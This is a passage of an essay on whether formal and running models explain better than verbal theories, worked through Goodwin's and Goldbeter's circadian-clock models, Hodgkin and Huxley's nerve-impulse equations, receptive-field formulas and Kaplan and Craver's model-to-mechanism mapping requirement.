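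Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that some ambiguities remain after a theory is written as equations. Stress is one example. If stress is a state of the body, cortisol measures it directly. If it is something a person feels, cortisol is at best an indirect sign of it, and an injection of cortisol might not produce it. The equation from the work-stress model is mathematically unambiguous, but psychologists can still disagree about whether it describes stress.

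Oude Maatman is answering researchers such as Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021), who in *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers* called on psychologists to use formal theory. They disagree about what a test can show. A successful prediction may not favour one theory over others, because the others may have predicted the same thing. Oude Maatman accepts that formal models help with this problem, since few rivals will predict exactly the same number. But when a prediction fails, researchers can blame a bad measurement instead of the theory. Oude Maatman argues that formal models can make this problem worse, because an exact prediction needs an exact and valid measurement, which psychologists often don't have. Robinaugh and colleagues suggest formalising the theory of the measurement as well, to make its assumptions explicit, but Oude Maatman replies that knowing a questionnaire's assumptions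 does not improve it.

I find no conflict between this argument and the charge it is set against.

### Running a system in one's head

While writing a simulation of learning for his doctorate, Hintzman repeatedly changed the program to get a particular result, but it kept doing something else. He attributes such failures to ordinary limits of human thought, which psychologists share with the people they study. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and they are poor at tracking several changing quantities together.

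Pierre Barrouillet's theory of working memory is a good test because it is successful and fairly simple. It concerns tasks in which people memorise items and deal with distractions in between. The theory holds that memories fade while people attend to a distraction, and that people refresh them in the pauses. Barrouillet and colleagues concluded that forgetting depends on cognitive load, the balance between the time taken up by distractions and the time left for refreshing. It seems to follow that if the load stays the same, the number of distractions makes no difference.

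Oberauer and Lewandowsky coded the theory as a program. Ecker and Lewandowsky report that the program reproduced most of the standard findings, which supported the theory, but that the number of distractions did matter when the load was high.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a memory has a full strength of 10, loses 3 during each distraction and regains 2 in the pause that follows. Its strength is 8 after two distractions and pauses and 4 after six, although the load is the same throughout. If the distractions are easier, so that the memory loses 2 and has time to regain up to 3, it returns to 10 after every pause. The verbal prediction is therefore right only for the easier distractions.

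People can also go wrong when they reason in the opposite direction, from a result to the mechanism behind it. In some experiments, participants learn to sort examples into categories and are then tested on each category's prototype, the central pattern from which the experimenter made the examples. They sometimes classify the prototype better than the examples, though they did not see it during training. Researchers usually concluded, as Hintzman once did, that people must work out the prototype and store it.

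Hintzman later showed that a model that stores only examples can produce such results. Suppose four faces are each made by changing a different feature of one original face. Each differs from the original in one feature and from the other three in two. Two identical faces have a similarity of 1, which halves for every feature that differs. A memory holds only the four altered faces and responds to any face by adding up its similarity to each of them. An altered face scores 1 for matching itself and a quarter for each of the other three, which makes 1.75. The original scores a half for each of the four, which makes 2, so it gets a stronger response than any of the stored faces even though the memory has never held it.

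Both results are easy to follow once pointed out, and a defender of verbal theories might say that more careful thought would have been enough. That may be true, but Hintzman's list of human failings includes hindsight, the tendency to feel that we would have predicted a result we already know. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2010), in *Computational Models as Aids to Better Reasoning in Psychology*, add that the same limits affect communication, so a theory may change when one scientist explains it to another. Scientists who run the same program will at least get the same answer.

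The arithmetic above can be done with a pencil, though, as long as the theory has numbers or at least a rule for combining them. A computer is then convenient for small cases and necessary for large ones.

### From vague predictions to no explanation

Ecker and Lewandowsky conclude that verbal theories lead to real progress only if scientists eventually specify them well enough to implement. Otherwise, they argue, it stays unclear what each part of the theory contributes to the explanation. The verbal theories of the phonological loop and consolidation support this argument, since both were worded so loosely that almost any result would fit.

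These examples do not show that words never explain. In Barrouillet's theory, the number of distractions matters because, when distractions take up most of the time, each one does more damage than the next pause can repair. Oberauer and Lewandowsky needed a program to discover this, but a reader can understand the explanation from that one sentence without running anything. The program's output alone, a table of recall scores, would have explained less.

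Verbal theories can also make predictions risky enough to test. Oude Maatman suggests predicting a whole pattern of effects instead of one. A theory that predicts only that one group will do better than another has an even chance of being right by luck. Predicting the direction of six independent differences lowers that chance to 1 in 64 and requires no equations. Oude Maatman's other example, the double helix of DNA, is less convincing as a success for verbal theory, because James Watson and Francis Crick relied on X-ray measurements and built a scale model with the correct distances and angles.

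Some fields may not be ready for formal models. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that good psychological theories are hard to build for deeper reasons than a lack of effort, including a shortage of robust phenomena to explain. Woensdregt and colleagues recommend formal modelling as one of five good practices, along with others such as stating assumptions and spelling out rival theories. They say that which practice matters most depends on the subject and on how much scientists already know about it. Vanhasbroeck (2025), in *No need to be indirect*, welcomes psychologists' growing use of mathematics to state their theories, but acknowledges that it is controversial.

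How much a verbal theory loses by leaving out numbers depends on the question. To explain why a phobia can return after successful treatment, it may be enough to say that the old fear memory survived alongside the new one. But predicting whether the phobia will return in a particular patient requires knowing how strong each memory is. Some questions that sound purely qualitative also depend on quantities, such as whether two groups of cells that act on each other will settle down or oscillate.

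## A worked case: does a feedback loop described in words oscillate?

Fruit flies keep a daily rhythm even without external cues to the time of day. In the early 1970s, Ronald Konopka found mutant flies whose rhythm was too short, too long or missing, and traced all three defects to one gene, which he named *period*, or *per*. In 1990, Hardin, Hall and Rosbash showed that the amount of the gene's messenger RNA (the copy from which a cell makes protein) rises and falls once a day. The amount of the protein, PER, does the same about eight hours later. In the mutants, these chemical rhythms were also short, long or missing.

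Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms* (2012) describes the loop that Hardin, Hall and Rosbash proposed to explain this. The cell copies the gene and makes PER. PER builds up, moves into the nucleus and somehow stops the cell from copying the gene. With little new PER arriving, the PER in the nucleus breaks down, the gene becomes active again, and the cycle restarts.

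A cell that fits this description need not keep a rhythm. PER might rise too far, fall a little too far, and settle after a few smaller and smaller swings at a level where the cell makes as much as it loses. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that even the researchers who made negative feedback famous in the 1940s thought of it mainly as a way to keep something steady. Most people who run through the steps in their heads will think the rhythm must continue, because the last step leads back to the first, but that cannot show whether the swings die out.

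In the simplest version of the loop, the oscillations always die out. Suppose that only the messenger RNA and the protein matter, that each decays in proportion to its amount, and that the protein represses the gene without delay. Conrad (1999), in *Mathematical Models of Biochemical Oscillations*, proves that such a system cannot keep oscillating. Negative feedback alone is therefore not enough to make a biological clock, although it is essential. According to *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators*, every biological oscillator described so far has it.

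### Goodwin's equations

Brian Goodwin wrote down equations for a loop of this kind in the 1960s, long before anyone had measured PER. He was thinking of genes in bacteria. His best-known version has three substances, and it is simplest when all three decay at the same rate:

dX/dt = a/(1 + Zⁿ) − kX

dY/dt = bX − kY

dZ/dt = cY − kZ

For the fly, X can be the amount of *per* messenger RNA, Y the PER outside the nucleus and Z the PER inside it, which represses the gene. The constant a is the fastest rate at which the cell can copy the gene, while b and c set how quickly X gives rise to Y and Y to Z. The constant k is the fraction of each substance that disappears per unit of time. One unit of Z is the amount that halves the copying rate.

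The exponent n sets how sharply the gene responds to the repressor. When Z rises from half a unit to two units, copying falls from 67% to 33% of its maximum if n is 1, from 89% to 11% if n is 3, and from 99.9% to 0.1% if n is 10. A high exponent can arise when several repressor molecules have to act together.

At a steady state, the cell makes each substance as fast as it loses it, so kX = a/(1 + Zⁿ), kY = bX and kZ = cY. Together these give

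k³Z = abc/(1 + Zⁿ)

As Z increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they are equal at exactly one value of Z. The loop therefore has one steady state, and the question is whether it returns there after a disturbance.

### The condition for a lasting rhythm

Let x, y and z be small departures from the steady state. To a good approximation, they obey

dx/dt = −kx − sz

dy/dt = bx − ky

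dz/dt = cy − kz

where s is the drop in copying for each extra unit of repressor. Calculus gives s = anZⁿ⁻¹/(1 + Zⁿ)². Now look for departures that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt). For these, each rate of change is λ times the quantity itself, so (λ + k)x = −sz, (λ + k)y = bx and (λ + k)z = cy. Multiplying the three equations together and cancelling xyz leaves

(λ + k)³ = −g, where g = sbc

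This has three solutions. One is λ = −k − ∛g, which is negative, so that part of the disturbance dies out. The other two are

λ = −k + ½∛g ± i(√3/2)∛g

The imaginary part makes the disturbance oscillate. The real part, −k + ½∛g, determines whether the oscillations grow or shrink. They grow if ∛g > 2k, that is, if g > 8k³.

It remains to find out how large g can be. Substituting the steady-state equation into the formula for s gives

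g = k³ · n · Zⁿ/(1 + Zⁿ)

The last fraction is always less than 1, so g is less than nk³ and can exceed 8k³ only if n is greater than 8.

If n is 3, g is below 3k³ and every small disturbance dies out quickly, with each swing less than a quarter as high as the one before. If n is 10, the swings grow when 10Z¹⁰/(1 + Z¹⁰) is more than 8, so Z¹⁰ must be more than 4 and Z more than about 1.15. When Z¹⁰ is 4, the repressor holds copying down to a fifth of its maximum. The swings cannot grow for ever, because the copying rate cannot exceed a, and the loop has no other steady state to settle into. In Conrad's simulations with a, b and c equal to 1 and k equal to 0.1, the loop goes into a regular cycle when n is 10 and settles down when n is 5.

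The 8 comes from how the loop's three stages weaken a wave in the repressor. At the borderline, each stage smooths the wave, halving its height relative to the average level and delaying it by a sixth of a cycle. The three delays add up to half a cycle, and repression adds another half by turning peaks into troughs, so the wave returns in step with itself but an eighth as high. To sustain the wave, the gene has to magnify it eightfold. A 1% rise in the repressor lowers copying by less than n%, so the gene magnifies the wave less than n times, and n must be greater than 8.

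Equal decay rates are the most favourable case for oscillation. Under Conrad's more general condition, n must be more than 9 if one of the three substances decays twice as fast as the other two, and more than 14.4 if it decays five times as fast.

### Goodwin's simulation and Griffith's algebra

Goodwin ran his equations on an analog computer, an electrical machine whose voltages represented the concentrations, and reported lasting oscillations without deriving this condition. Griffith (1968) returned to the equations in *Mathematics of cellular control processes I. Negative feedback to one gene*, and Gonze and Ruoff (2020), in *The Goodwin Oscillator and its Legacy*, credit Griffith with the proof that n must be larger than 8. They say that Goodwin's runs used an exponent of 1 and that the oscillations must have been numerical artefacts.

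In 2008, Catherine Lloyd of the University of Auckland coded the three-substance circuit from Goodwin's 1965 paper in CellML, a computer language for describing biological models. The exponent n is 1 in her file, and the model does not oscillate. Conrad's condition requires n to be more than 8.4 for oscillation at the file's decay rates (1, 0.6 and 0.8 per second).

Lloyd suspected that the program lacked time delays, which Goodwin mentioned in the paper's text but left out of the equations. But delays alone could not have sustained an oscillation. When n is 1, a 1% rise in the repressor lowers copying by less than 1%, so a disturbance shrinks with each trip around the loop, however long the trip takes.

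Some of Goodwin's other models do oscillate. Banks and Mahaffy (1978) point out that certain early ones that oscillated on the analog computer had no damping terms. Gonze and Ruoff describe a two-substance model from 1963 in which the cell removes each substance at a constant rate, however little of it is left. The concentrations oscillate like a pendulum without friction. If a disturbance makes the swings larger or smaller, they stay that way, which should not happen in a reliable clock. The concentrations can also fall below zero. Goodwin added the third substance partly to fix these faults.

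Bechtel and Abrahamsen give different numbers for this episode, saying that Goodwin concluded an n of 2 or 3 was enough and that Griffith found it had to be more than 9. Lloyd's version of the equations supports Gonze and Ruoff on the first point, and the algebra supports them on the second. If n is exactly 9 and Z is 1.3, g is about 8.2k³, so the loop oscillates.

By either account, Goodwin ran a formal model and drew a false conclusion about it. The verbal description did not settle whether the loop oscillates, and the first simulation gave the wrong answer. A more accurate simulation would have exposed the mistake, as Lloyd's did 43 years later, but only for the values tried. Griffith's result holds for every value of a, b, c and k.

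### Getting a rhythm with realistic numbers

According to Gonze and Ruoff, the usual ways repressors act together on a gene rarely give exponents above 3 or 4. The algebra therefore gives little reason to expect oscillations from Goodwin's equations as they stand, and since the 1970s modellers have looked for realistic changes that would let the loop oscillate.

One is to add steps. The repressor might have to go through several chemical changes before it can act, and a long chain of steps works like a delay. *The ups and downs of biological oscillators* (Rombouts, Verplaetse and Gelens, 2023) gives Tyson and Othmer's 1978 formula, which says that a loop of N substances can oscillate only if n is greater than 1/cosᴺ(π/N). With equal decay rates, the thresholds for n are as follows.

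| Substances in the loop | n must be more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | no value is enough |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 |

With more stages, each one needs to delay the wave by a smaller part of a cycle, so it flattens the wave less. A loop of five substances can oscillate with an exponent of 3. Adding more substances lowers the threshold toward 1 but never below it.

Another change is to how the repressor is removed. In Goodwin's equations, a fixed fraction of it disappears per unit of time, however much there is. If an enzyme removes it, the rate has a limit and is better described by VZ/(J + Z), where V is the maximum rate and J is the level of Z at which the enzyme works at half that rate. Conrad analyses a version that Bliss and Painter proposed in the 1980s, in which the exponent and J are both 1 and the constants are set so that a small surplus of any of the three substances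 decays at the same rate. This loop oscillates if a is more than 8 times V.

The number 8 appears again, but now as a ratio between two speeds, which a cell can achieve much more easily than an exponent of 8. The enzyme now supplies the magnification that the gene could not. At the borderline, Z is 8 and the enzyme is working at eight-ninths of its top speed, so it has little capacity left. If the cell makes repressor 1% faster, Z has to rise by almost 10% before removal matches production again.

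The original exponent may not be unrealistic either. In *The Goodwin Model*, Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé (2013) replaced the repression formula with a detailed model of a protein to which enzymes attach up to ten phosphate groups, one after another. This protein activates the gene until it carries all ten. The detailed model produced nearly the same oscillations as Goodwin's equations with a high exponent, as long as the phosphate reactions were fast. When they made those reactions 10,000 times slower, the oscillations stopped. They also had to assume that enzymes remove the last phosphate much faster than the others, and they found no experimental evidence for this.

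### Goldbeter's model of the fly clock

The first of these models to represent the fly's loop in any detail came from Albert Goldbeter (1995), in *A Model for Circadian Oscillations in the Drosophila Period Protein (PER)*. It has five quantities, which are the messenger RNA (M), PER with no, one or two phosphate groups, and PER in the nucleus (P_N). The equation for the messenger RNA is

dM/dt = v_s K_Iⁿ/(K_Iⁿ + P_Nⁿ) − v_m M/(K_m + M)

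The first term is Goodwin's repression again, with v_s as the maximum rate and K_I as the level of nuclear PER that halves that rate. The second term describes an enzyme breaking down the messenger RNA, with v_m as the enzyme's top speed and K_m as the amount of messenger RNA at which it works at half that speed. Goldbeter therefore used both remedies, extra steps and enzymes with a limited speed. He concluded that the phosphate steps add delays, which make the feedback more likely to produce a rhythm.

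For some values of the constants, the five quantities soon settled at steady values. For others, which Goldbeter argued were biologically plausible, they went into a lasting 24-hour cycle, with the messenger RNA peaking several hours before the protein, as it does in flies. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that the cycle appeared only when the maximum rate of PER breakdown lay between two critical values. Within that range, the period varied from 19.3 to 64 hours. This suggested an explanation for Konopka's mutants, since a mutation that changed how quickly PER breaks down could make the fly's day shorter or longer. According to the *goldbeter5* entry in JWS Online, a library of runnable models, curators have reproduced a figure from Goldbeter's paper.

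Goldbeter had shown that a loop like the one Hardin, Hall and Rosbash proposed could keep time, but not that the fly's clock works this way. PER turned out to lack the part it would need to attach to DNA, so it cannot shut off its gene directly. Biologists later found that it enters the nucleus bound to another protein and interferes with two others that would otherwise activate the gene. Goldbeter's equations contain only the net effect, that more PER in the nucleus means less copying of the gene. They leave out the other proteins, so they are no more specific about how PER reduces copying than the "somehow" in the verbal account.

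Two models of the loop can also both oscillate but differ in much else. In Goodwin's three-substance model, the period gets shorter if the repressor decays faster, whereas in Goldbeter's, as Gonze and Ruoff point out, the period gets longer if PER breaks down faster. Both models are reasonable ways to formalise the same short verbal description of PER, and someone who had only that description could have argued for either result.

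### Putting the mechanism back together

Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the fly clock to correct what they see as a bias in the philosophy of mechanisms. In an influential definition, Machamer, Darden and Craver describe a mechanism as producing regular changes from "start or set-up conditions to finish or termination conditions". This definition suits a process such as the breakdown of sugar, which a biologist can follow step by step on paper. A clock has no finish, and each of its parts affects all the others and, after a delay, itself.

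Bechtel and Abrahamsen distinguish decomposing a mechanism like this, which means finding its parts and what each one does, from recomposing it, which means working out how the parts, organised and acting together, produce the phenomenon. Konopka's mutants and the measurements of PER contributed to decomposition, and Goldbeter's equations to recomposition. When a model's variables and terms correspond to the parts and operations that biologists have found, and the model shows how these behave over time, Bechtel and Abrahamsen call the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation.

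Bechtel and Abrahamsen think recomposition needs more than careful thought. By the late 1990s, biologists had added a positive feedback loop to the negative one in their account of the circadian clock. In *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen write that the two loops and their nonlinear reactions make it "impossible to determine simply through mental simulations" whether the rhythm will last.

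This is a good argument for formal models but a weaker one for the claim that a model must run. Griffith used a proof to work out how Goodwin's loop behaves, and the proof yields an explanation that fits in a few sentences. A wave shrinks to an eighth of its height as it travels around the loop, and it has to regain that height for the oscillation to last. A defender of running models can reply that Goodwin's loop is unusually simple, and that even there the short derivation depends on giving all three substances the same decay rate. Goldbeter's model has five equations, and he found its rhythm by trying out values.

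Simulation becomes harder to avoid when many clocks interact. In mammals, the main clock is two small clusters of neurons above the point where the optic nerves cross. In mice, each cluster has 8,000 to 10,000 neurons. When David Welsh and colleagues separated such neurons in a dish, their periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. Yet the animals' daily rhythms are very regular. In 2005, Gonze and colleagues simulated a thousand Goodwin-type oscillators, each releasing a signalling molecule that the neurons are known to use. When the oscillators did not respond to the molecule, their periods varied widely, much as the separated neurons' periods had. When the strength of the response was 0.5, the oscillators synchronized.

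## When a running model only describes

The owl program that looks up recorded sounds in a long table turns the head the right way, but few people would accept it as an account of how owls locate sounds. If it isn't one, a model can run without explaining. The best-known proposal about what else a model needs comes from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011). In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, they argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. They call this requirement model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M.

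### The 3M requirement

Under the full requirement, the variables in a successful explanatory model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism behind the target phenomenon. The dependencies between those variables, which may be mathematical, must correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's components. The owl program that compares two sound waves could meet this requirement, because the shifts it tries might correspond to delays in the owl's nerve fibres, but the table cannot, because nothing in it corresponds to anything between the owl's ears and its neck.

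The argument for 3M starts from the idea that a model can predict well without explaining. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but the storm would come even if somebody smashed every barometer, as Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) quotes another of Craver's examples, the slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths on two logarithmic scales. It gives roughly the same answers as a person with a pencil, but most people don't multiply that way.

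Neither the barometer nor the slide rule shows what produces the phenomenon or how it would change if someone interfered with its causes. For example, a child who forgets 7 × 8 will get 17 × 8 wrong but 12 × 3 right, and no damage to a slide rule would produce the same pattern of errors.

Kaplan and Craver add that mechanisms produce phenomena in the brain. If so, a model has to describe at least part of the mechanism behind a phenomenon to explain it. Critics dispute this requirement, which Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, describes as the claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. Some philosophers think a mathematical model can explain without referring to a mechanism at all.

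The philosophers James Woodward and Michael Rescorla have also objected that mechanists like Craver would have to reject the ideal gas law as an explanation, because it relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver reply that whether the law explains depends on what needs explaining. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the law helps to explain why, because she can use it to work out what would have happened at another temperature. If she asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact more precisely. Philosophers call an explanation by earlier causes etiological, and an explanation by the parts at work inside a thing constitutive. 3M applies only to constitutive explanations.

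By this reasoning, even the table of owl sounds can explain something. Somebody who asks why the owl turned right can learn from the table which sounds would have made it turn left. But the table doesn't explain how the owl does it.

3M only separates models that contain some information about the mechanism from models that contain none. Siegel and Craver reject the stricter readings that a model must describe the whole mechanism and that more detail automatically makes a better explanation.

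Even an elaborate simulation can fail this requirement. Zhao and colleagues reviewed simulated societies whose members are large language models, and found that researchers often judged the simulations by whether their output seemed believable. Believable output is weak evidence that people produce the same social pattern in the same way.

### Hodgkin and Huxley's equations

Philosophers have argued a great deal about whether 3M gives the right verdict on the model of the nerve impulse that Hodgkin and Huxley published in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952). They worked on the squid's giant nerve fibre, which is about half a millimetre wide. During an impulse, the voltage across its membrane rises by roughly 100 millivolts and falls back within a few milliseconds. Their main equation treats a square centimetre of membrane as an electrical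 circuit:

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_L(V − V_L)

I is the total current through the membrane, and V is the voltage measured from its resting value. (Hodgkin and Huxley used the opposite sign for V.) The first term on the right is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the currents carried by potassium ions, sodium ions and a small leak of other ions. Each G is a maximum conductance, a measure of how easily that kind of ion can cross. V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which each current would stop. The standard values are 1 microfarad for C; 36, 120 and 0.3 millisiemens for G_K, G_Na and G_L; and −12, 115 and 10.6 millivolts for V_K, V_Na and V_L.

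The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and set how much of each maximum conductance is available. They obey three equations of the same form:

dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n n

dm/dt = α_m(1 − m) − β_m m

dh/dt = α_h(1 − h) − β_h h

The rates α and β depend only on the voltage. At 6.3 °C, per millisecond, they are:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0.01(10 − V)/(e^((10 − V)/10) − 1) | 0.125 e^(−V/80) |
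| m | 0.1(25 − V)/(e^((25 − V)/10) − 1) | 4 e^(−V/18) |
| h | 0.07 e^(−V/20) | 1/(e^((30 − V)/10) + 1) |

At a constant voltage, n settles at α_n/(α_n + β_n). At rest this is about 0.32, so n⁴ is about 0.01 and the potassium conductance is 1% of its maximum. At 100 millivolts above rest, n settles at 0.96 and the conductance at 86%.

An impulse starts when a shock raises V far enough. The quantity m rises within a fraction of a millisecond and lets sodium ions in, which raises both V and m further. More slowly, h falls and cuts off the sodium current, while n rises and lets potassium ions out, so V drops back.

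Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations to experiments in which no impulse occurred. A voltage clamp, an electronic device, held the membrane at a chosen voltage while they recorded the current. With V constant, the charging term is zero and the rates do not change, so n, m and h follow simple exponential curves. For potassium, they obtained curves from one fibre at twelve voltages, from 6 to 109 millivolts above rest. They found the rates that best matched the curves from several fibres, then looked for simple formulas relating the rates to voltage.

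Hodgkin and Huxley also chose the fourth power of n because it fitted their data. The potassium conductance rises after a delay when the voltage goes up, but falls without a delay when the voltage comes down. If n is rising from 0 to 1, it reaches 0.39 after half of its time constant, but n⁴ is only 0.02. If n is falling from 1 to 0, it reaches 0.61 in the same time and n⁴ falls to 0.14, so most of the conductance has already gone. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* describes the physical idea behind the fourth power, which is that several charged particles must all move into position before ions can cross, but one particle moving back is enough to stop them. Hodgkin and Huxley thought that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but the improvement was not worth the complication.

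Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated what the membrane would do with the clamp off. For an impulse travelling along the fibre, they had to guess its speed and work out the voltage step by step. The calculated voltage went towards infinity in one direction if the guess was too low and in the other if it was too high. They adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to rest. Using the radius, internal resistance and membrane capacity measured on one fibre, they got a speed of 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in the same fibre was 21.2, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

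The Physiological Society's *Hodgkin and Huxley's modelling of the action potential* reports that the work took over a million calculations, to six decimal places, on a hand-cranked machine. Hodgkin and Huxley left some of the calculated impulses unfinished, partly because of the labour. The equations gave roughly the right shape for the impulse and the right recovery time before the fibre could fire again. They also gave a result that is hard to foresee from a verbal description. If a current holds the membrane 30 millivolts below rest for a while and then stops, the calculated membrane fires an impulse, as real fibres often did. The calculated exchange of potassium ions during an impulse was too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for the error.

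Hodgkin and Huxley had not adjusted anything to improve the match with these results. They remarked that doing so would have been extremely difficult, because they usually could not predict how a change to one equation would affect the outcome. This is a strong argument for running models. In the textbook chapter *The Hodgkin–Huxley Model of the Action Potential*, Sterratt credits the model with insights into the mechanism that experiments alone could not provide.

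### What the equations explained

Hodgkin and Huxley did not think this success showed how ions get through the membrane. They offered a physical picture of n, in which potassium ions can cross only where four particles are in the right place, but warned that it was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". They thought equations of a very different form could have fitted the clamp records equally well and would probably have predicted the impulse just as well.

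Huxley (2002) recalled that his 1945 paper with Hodgkin offered four possible explanations, none of them correct. The two later supposed that negatively charged carriers moved sodium ions across the membrane. Calculations based on this idea matched reasonably well the sodium currents they measured just after a change in voltage. But the carriers should also have produced a large outward current first, and they found no sign of one with the voltage clamp. The exact power of n was also an unreliable guide to how the membrane works. In 1960, Kenneth Cole and John Moore found that under some conditions the potassium current started so late that they needed the 25th power of n to fit it, which is hard to interpret as a count of particles.

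Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) uses the model to illustrate several ways a model can be useful without explaining. It can summarise data, leave the crucial details unspecified, or show how something could work, whether or not it actually works that way. As Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024) summarise the argument in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, scientists could explain the impulse only after they discovered ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane.

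The philosopher Marcel Weber took the opposite view in 2008. He held that biological explanations get their force from the laws of physics and chemistry, and Hodgkin and Huxley had applied such laws to the conditions in a squid's nerve. Craver (2008), in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, admitted that the model looked like an ideal case for this view, because features of the impulse can be derived from laws and background conditions. But he replied that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves "insist that their model is not an explanation".

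But on the same page as their warning about the equations, Hodgkin and Huxley also wrote that fairly simple changes in permeability "are a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had calculated. The two passages concern different phenomena. Hodgkin and Huxley claimed to explain the impulse by the changes in permeability, but only to describe the changes themselves.

Applying 3M to each target separately gives the same result. The voltage and the sodium and potassium currents in the main equation stood for things physiologists could measure. Richard Keynes, for example, had measured how much sodium enters a fibre and how much potassium leaves it with each impulse, and the amounts calculated from the model agreed well with his measurements. The quantities n, m and h had no known counterparts. So the model mapped onto the mechanism of the impulse, but not onto the mechanism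 of the permeability changes. By Siegel and Craver's own standard, a model that represents even some of a mechanism's organisation is a genuine, if incomplete, explanation.

A defender of Craver's verdict could say that the shape of the impulse depends mostly on how the permeabilities change, so an account that only describes those changes leaves the most important part unexplained. But every mechanistic explanation takes some behaviour of the parts for granted. Biologists can explain the impulse by ion channels without first explaining why the channel proteins fold as they do.

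In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy goes further and treats the missing molecular detail as a strength. On this reading, the omission is deliberate, and the model explains the whole cell's behavior as the combined result of many small events. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 potassium channels, each open 30% of the time. About 3,000 are open at any moment, and the current depends on how many are open, not on which ones. That number typically varies by only about 46, or 1.5%, so an equation for the average fraction leaves out very little that affects the voltage. With ten channels, the typical variation would be almost half the average, and the same equation would be a poor approximation.

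Hodgkin and Huxley could not have described their model in terms of ion channels. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that their papers never mention channels, and *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* recounts that how and where the currents crossed the membrane was still an open question. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded currents through single channels in 1976, and Roderick MacKinnon's group published the structure of a potassium channel in 1998. The voltage-controlled potassium channels in nerve have four similar subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, which fits the model's n⁴ term well. Sodium channels fit the m³h term less well. They have four sections with voltage sensors instead of three, and their inactivation is not independent of their opening, although the separate factors m³ and h imply that it is.

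These discoveries gave n a counterpart in the membrane, but they did not change the equations. A program that ran them in 1960 would produce the same impulse today. If n explains more now than it did then, running the model cannot be the reason. Potassium channels already had four subunits in 1952, so one could say the mapping held then and only the evidence was missing. But if very different equations would have predicted the impulse equally well, running these equations could not have supplied that evidence.

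### The difference of two bell curves

Another of Kaplan and Craver's cases is a formula for how cells early in the visual system respond to light. Each cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. In 1953, Stephen Kuffler reported that light in the centre of the patch excites some of the cat's retinal cells, while light in the surrounding ring inhibits them. In other cells it is the other way round. Robert Rodieck later described such a field as a tall, narrow bell curve minus a low, wide one:

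S(r) = A e^(−r²/2a²) − B e^(−r²/2b²)

S is the cell's sensitivity to light at a distance r from the centre. A and a are the height and width of the narrow curve, and B and b are those of the wide one. Both curves are Gaussians, so this is called the difference-of-Gaussians model.

To predict the response to a round spot of light, add up the sensitivity over the spot. Leaving out a constant factor, a centred spot of radius R gives

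Aa²(1 − e^(−R²/2a²)) − Bb²(1 − e^(−R²/2b²))

Suppose A is 1, a is 1, B is 0.1 and b is 3. The response is 0.34 for a spot of radius 1, 0.69 for radius 2, 0.63 for radius 3 and 0.22 for radius 6, and it approaches 0.1 for very large spots. The formula therefore predicts that enlarging a spot eventually weakens the response, as happens in real cells.

The formula alone doesn't explain why this happens. A cell might receive separate excitatory and inhibitory signals, each with its own bell-shaped spread, or a single set of signals whose strengths happen to follow the combined curve. In the retina, the two curves plausibly correspond to different cells. The cells that send signals to the brain get their central response through bipolar cells, which collect signals from the light receptors. Horizontal cells gather signals from a wider area and oppose the central response. If the wide curve represents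 the horizontal cells' contribution, then b depends on how far they spread, and silencing them should have the same effect as setting B to zero, which would raise the response to a very large spot from 0.1 to 1.

The formula also fits cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. These cells inherit much of their surround from the retina, so the two curves need not correspond to two separate inputs to the thalamic cell. So a good fit cannot show which mapping is right, or whether one exists. In *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan argues that the distinction between describing and explaining helps make sense of how modellers refine their models. Here, they could start with a formula that fits and then look for the cells behind each term.

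### A deep network that copies a neuron

A more recent model reproduces its target far more closely than the receptive-field formula does, but its inner parts have no such candidate counterparts in the target. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained deep networks to imitate a pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cortex whose branches receive thousands of inputs. Their target was a detailed simulation of a rat cell. The network received the same random inputs as the simulation and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated cell would fire. It needed five to eight layers to do this accurately.

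The network's inputs correspond to the cell's inputs and its output to the cell's firing, but its layers do not correspond to branches, channels or anything else in the cell. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) calls a model "global" if it specifies only which inputs produce which outputs, and reports that mechanists deny that such models explain. The network fails 3M as an account of how the cell works. Cao and Yamins have proposed 3M++, a looser version of the requirement, with deep networks in mind.

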